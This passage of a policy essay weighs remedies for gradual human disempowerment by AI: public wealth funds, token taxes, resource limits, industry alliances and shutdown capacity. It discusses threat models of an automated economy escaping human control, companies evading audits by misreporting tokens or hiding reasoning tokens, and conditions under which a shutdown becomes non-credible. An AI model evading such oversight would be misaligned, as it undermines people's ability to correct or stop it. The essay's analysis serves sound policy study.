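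Alaska also shows how easily a legislature can cut such a payment. A formula set the dividend until 2016, when lawmakers facing a budget shortfall began choosing the amount themselves. The next year they paid $1,100 instead of more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The formula is still in state law, and the Juneau Independent reports that it would have paid well over $3,500 in 2026. In April the state House passed a budget with a dividend of $1,500 and more money for schools, according to KMXT's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). Residents eventually got $1,200, including $200 to help with energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

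The fund also pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, so a bigger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. But the Juneau Empire reports that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. Apparently they are more generous when they need votes. This is encouraging as long as elections decide who governs, but a dividend could shrink if they no longer did.

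Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds over $300,000 per person but pays no dividend to citizens. The government spends part of the return through its budget, and a guideline limits this to about 3% of the fund a year, or roughly $9,000 per person. The fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If foreign AI companies made Norwegian workers unnecessary, Norwegians would at least own part of those companies. Other countries without an AI industry could also invest in foreign companies through a national fund.

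Very few countries could afford a fund large enough for people to live on. A fund paying out 3% a year would need $500,000 per person to provide an income of $15,000. For the whole United States, that would be about $170 trillion, nearly as much as all American households own today. A smaller fund could reach that size if it grew with the machine economy. If a government invested $10,000 per person and the fund grew by 30% a year, it would reach $500,000 per person in about 15 years. At 5% a year, it would reach only about $21,000 in the same time.

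The fund would therefore have to own the companies that grow fastest, including startups that savers can't easily buy into. A government could require every new AI company to give the fund some of its shares, though founders might then move elsewhere.

A basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone, could start much sooner than payments from a fund, because a government can pay for it from taxes. Either payment would make people depend on the state. A government could reduce this dependence by giving each person shares in their own name, which a court might protect as property. People who were short of money would be tempted to sell their shares, so the law might also have to forbid that.

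### Taxing AI by the token

Governments would also need something to tax. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share).

Here ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share falls from 60% to 6%, the maximum falls from about 46% of GDP to about 6%.

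Their March 2026 proposal is to tax the use of AI. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies already charge many customers by the token. A token tax would add a percentage to that charge. On a bill of $1,000, a 10% tax would be $100, which the AI company would owe to the government of the customer's country. Argentina could therefore collect the tax even if the model ran in Texas, and the company couldn't avoid it by moving its computers to a tax haven. Companies with revenue below a threshold would be exempt.

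The cloud provider, which runs the computers, would check the bill. Irwin and colleagues propose three stages:

1. The provider compares the tokens that the AI company reports with its own records.
2. If it can't verify the number, the company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Norway treats oil similarly, taxing it at an official price so that companies gain nothing by reporting a low one.
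3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model produced its output.

An AI company could try to cheat by counting the same text as fewer tokens, running a different model from the one it reports, or hiding the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet made the first two stages reliable. A tax introduced today would need the inspections, and companies would resist them because inspectors would see trade secrets.

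A company can also avoid the tax altogether by running an open model on its own computers, since nobody bills it for using the model. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, and hardware whose past use can be verified. Without such measures, the largest automated companies would probably escape the tax, because they could most easily afford their own data centres.

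The exemption for business customers is a more basic weakness. To avoid discouraging investment, the tax would apply only to final consumers. A bank that replaced its accountants with AI would not pay it, although Irwin and colleagues also want to remove the tax advantage that AI has over human workers. Nor would automated companies pay it when they sold to one another. The design makes sense if people have lost much of their wages but still do most of the consuming, and Irwin and colleagues limit their proposal to that case. If machines became the main consumers, governments would have to tax the machines.

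Falling prices could also shrink the revenue. Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing operations because a more efficient model can do the same work with half the operations, which would halve the tax. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so if the price of a token halved, the tax would too. A fixed charge per token would avoid this, though it would make cheap AI services much more expensive.

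A small country might not be free to set its own taxes. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened tariffs in return. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries the size of the European Union could resist such threats. That seems plausible for the EU, but the countries that most need the revenue may have much less bargaining power.

### Limits that don't depend on income

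Money from a fund or a tax wouldn't clean a river. For that, governments can put a price on pollution or limit the amount.

Carbon pricing is already common. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 direct pricing policies cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. They raised more than $107 billion in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016. The average price has doubled in ten years, but it is still far below the damage each tonne causes, which the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated at about $190 in 2023.

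Governments can also abolish these prices. Revenue from carbon taxes fell by 20% in 2025, largely because Canada ended its federal fuel charge in April, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. The charge was unpopular even though Canada had returned most of the money to households as rebates.

A tax may also protect people less if they lose their incomes. When the people downstream of the paper mill became poorer, a tax based on what they would pay for clean water fell, and the mill polluted more. If a law allowed only four batches, the mill would stop at four even if the people downstream had no money. The government could let mills trade the right to pollute, as many countries do with carbon permits. Rich companies would bid up the price of a permit, but total pollution wouldn't rise as long as the number of permits was fixed.

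Limits matter even more for land, because a pollution tax doesn't keep solar panels off it. In the earlier example, expensive electricity pushed the price of a year's grain for one adult above $2,000. If the law reserved enough cropland for food, farmers would have to outbid only one another, and the price of wheat could fall close to the cost of growing it. At a cost of $600 a hectare and a yield of 3.4 tonnes per hectare, that is about $176 a tonne, or $44 for a year's grain.

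Someone with no income still couldn't pay $44, but helping her would cost very little. A dividend of $1,000 would buy more than 20 years' grain at the lower price and less than six months' at the higher one. A modest fund might therefore keep people alive if a limit protected the land. Without a limit, the machines could outbid even a large fund.

Governments could protect water by reserving part of each river for people and by forbidding anyone to pump an aquifer faster than rain refills it. They could also limit waste heat, for example by capping energy use at ten times today's level, where waste heat would warm the Earth by about 0.1 to 0.3 °C. With energy use growing 3% a year, industry wouldn't reach that cap for about 78 years, so agreeing to it now would cost companies almost nothing. At 30% a year, they would reach it in less than nine years, and by then they would have a lot to lose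 from it.

Whoever sets a limit may choose the wrong number. A limit that is too strict wastes resources that could have made people better off, and one that is too loose does too little. Limits also can't cover a poison that nobody has discovered yet. But inspectors can check a limit on land more easily than officials can agree on the price of a lost life, since satellites already photograph which fields have solar panels.

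A later government could repeal a limit as easily as Canada repealed its fuel charge, so a limit also needs powerful defenders.

### Industries that need living customers

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch proposes strengthening the human economy of health care, farming, education and entertainment, in the hope that businesses will defend people. Companies in these industries would lose their customers if humanity died out, so they have a commercial reason to lobby for laws that keep people alive. He calls his aim "regulatory capture on the part of humanity". Regulatory capture normally means that an industry controls the officials who are supposed to regulate it, and Critch wants people to have similar control over the rules for machines.

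For this to work, such industries would have to profit enough from AI to keep up with the machine economy. Critch wrote in 2024 that they had about five years. He also wants social movements that celebrate humanity and laws that require human involvement in industry, for example so that someone is accountable. He expects successful companies to support both.

Critch chose health care for his startup, which uses AI to help patients with diagnosis and to represent their interests. He chose it partly because developers there have to work out how AI can look after people while respecting their right to refuse. He also considered international rivalry, and thinks the United States would be less alarmed if China developed much better hospitals than if it got much better at education or entertainment, which could also serve as propaganda. He believes products change more minds than reports do, and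 says ChatGPT did more to make people take AI seriously than all the policy papers before it.

In the comments, a reader asked how humanity could keep such protection with no economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that it couldn't, and that almost by definition people have to keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. People still have some influence over health care because they are its final customers, and he wants to preserve that influence before it disappears.

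This answer is consistent, but it means the plan can only preserve influence, not restore it. The plan also relies on people being able to pay. A patient who has lost her wages is a customer only if an insurer or the government pays for her treatment, and the hospital would then have more reason to please that payer. Public dividends would strengthen Critch's plan because patients could spend the money themselves.

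The interests of these industries also differ from those of the people they serve. A hospital company needs living patients, but it can earn money by treating asthma caused by dirty air. Farmers who own their land might earn more by leasing it to a solar developer than by growing wheat, so many might oppose a law reserving farmland for food. Food companies and tenant farmers would be more reliable allies. The plan would work better against extinction, which would hurt all these businesses, than against pollution that makes people ill.

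### Could people still shut it down?

Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and medicine. Officials would classify and test the algorithms, and companies would report how they use large amounts of computing power, as they already report on money and controlled substances. Critch and Russell cite a proposal by Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, to make companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips.

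Audits of individual companies wouldn't reveal a closed loop, because each company in it might look harmless. So Critch and Russell also call for one or more institutions to watch how automated companies interact worldwide and judge whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the "algorithmic economy". The main weakness is that if only some countries regulate harmful algorithms, the algorithms may still run in others.

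A shutdown can fail even if every machine turns off on command. Suppose a region's shops and warehouses hold enough food for ten days, but people would need 30 days to get deliveries moving without AI. Nobody would dare order a shutdown, and the companies would know it. The region could make the threat of a shutdown credible again by storing another 20 days' worth of food or by training more drivers. A weekend trial shutdown of a few automated warehouses would help officials estimate such numbers in advance.

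Critch and Russell give a good reason to run such trials early. In their production-web story, even the best ending is a shutdown that leads to decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. A government that still had human drivers and full warehouses could stop the same companies with much less harm.

Officials also need to know which AI belongs to whom. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose a new kind of company called an "A-corp", which AI systems would run but people would have to own. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and a public register would record what its AI agents may do. For example, an agent might be allowed to spend up to $10,000 in one market until a certain date. If it tried to spend more, the payment would fail, like a credit card payment over the limit.

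Registration would eventually have to be compulsory. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car could not have checked who owned it, and someone selling illegal goods would prefer not to check. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose penalising businesses that deal with unregistered agents. A regulator could use the same system to stop a harmful company from buying electricity or materials, as long as its suppliers complied.

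Compulsory human ownership would also rule out the robots in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, which keep their own earnings. But A-corps would let AI systems manage their own companies' property, which might speed up the loss of human control. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI's share of the economy will grow anyway, and that without A-corps most of the returns may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps' earnings and distribute the revenue. This reply addresses the concern about money well, but it is weaker on control, because an owner who doesn't understand what her company is doing can't direct it.

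### Keeping people in the decision

A law can require a person to approve a loan, a prison sentence or a military strike. Such a law preserves some work and authority for people, but the approval can easily become a formality. Someone who has to sign 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If the AI is nearly always right, she may start signing without reading.

Regulators could limit how many decisions one person approves and test whether that person is paying attention. Airports test attention by showing security staff X-ray images with fake weapons in them. A bank could insert some deliberately bad recommendations and count how many its loan officers reject. Following such rules costs money, so a bank in a country without them could offer cheaper loans.

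Kulveit and colleagues expect this difficulty with any limit on AI's influence, whether it requires human oversight, restricts what AI may own or taxes the revenue AI produces. The more value companies and countries give up by following a rule, the more they gain by evading it. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits as stopgaps and combine them with other kinds of work.

Better measurement would give people earlier warning that they are losing influence, but it wouldn't force anyone to act. The labour share doesn't distinguish AI income from income from buildings or ordinary machines, so "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests tracking AI's share of the economy separately. It also suggests measuring how many major company decisions AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

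Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen people's influence directly by making democratic processes faster and more representative. AI delegates could help by negotiating for people at the speed of other AI systems. A tenants' group could send one to a ten-minute planning hearing with 3,000 pages of evidence. But the tenants would have to trust the delegate without following the argument, which is the problem the researchers are trying to solve. So Kulveit and colleagues also propose requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand, at least in areas such as law and science.

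The most ambitious proposal is to learn how to align a whole society, including its companies, government and culture, as well as each AI system. This would need a new field of research that combines technical work on AI with economics and political science. The proposal is more a research programme than a remedy, and Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

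The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees and finds all the known options horrible. The less pessimistic *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people will stop earning wages but calls the argument that they will lose economic power unconvincing as stated. If this objection is right, good property laws and a fair distribution of shares might preserve much of people's influence, and the lack of a plan would matter less.

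### Acting before the leverage is gone

Nearly all these remedies need a government that still responds to people. People would therefore have to adopt them while they have influence, and a remedy that would work today might be impossible to adopt later.

Suppose a major law takes six years to negotiate, and people can pass it only while they have at least half of their present leverage. If their leverage falls by 5% a year, it halves in about 13.5 years, so they can wait more than seven years before starting negotiations. If it falls by 10% a year, it halves in about 6.6 years, so they have to start within about seven months. Nobody can measure leverage this precisely, but the example shows why a modest change in the speed of automation could leave almost no time to prepare.

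Voters have little reason to accept a heavy tax or a strict rule before the harm is visible, so a law with a trigger could help. For example, a parliament could pass a token tax now that takes effect only if the labour share falls below 50%, or a dividend that rises as wages fall. Irwin and colleagues similarly propose phasing in their tax once AI profits become very large. Companies that don't expect AI to transform the economy would have little reason to object, because they wouldn't expect to pay.

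Legislators could ignore such triggers, as Alaska's legislators ignore the state's formula and appropriate a different amount. A trigger in a constitution would be harder to ignore, but a government that controlled the courts could still do so.

People may defend a payment they already receive more strongly than one they have only been promised. Alaska's dividend has survived more than 40 years of elections, even though lawmakers have cut it. This favors starting a fund early, even if it pays very little at first. There is a similar case for building food stores and training operators early, because they give people more leverage once they exist. A basic income gives people leverage only indirectly, by letting them refuse bad work or afford to go on strike.

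### The cost of going slower

Some remedies would also delay things that people badly want. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If automated driving could prevent half of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to about 3 million more deaths. New medicines could save many more lives, and people in poor countries who have never been able to see a doctor might gain the most from a cheap AI one.

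Delay also costs income. Suppose AI raised economic growth from 2% to 5% a year. A country that waited five years to adopt it would have an economy about 13% smaller after 20 years than if it had started at once. A rich country could bear that fairly easily, but a family that can't afford enough food would have good reason to object.

Moving fast also harms people. Irwin and colleagues compare the risk from AI with the period between 1790 and 1830, when British output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. Many hand weavers who lost their trade in those years died before wages recovered, so the growth that made their grandchildren richer came too late to help them.

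Some remedies give up much more of AI's benefit than others. A wealth fund or a limit on farmland doesn't have to delay a medical discovery. Requiring a human driver in every lorry would give up most of the savings from automated driving, and possibly some of the lives it would save. If the purpose is to preserve people's ability to take over, a country could let the lorries drive themselves and pay a reserve of drivers to practise a few days each month.
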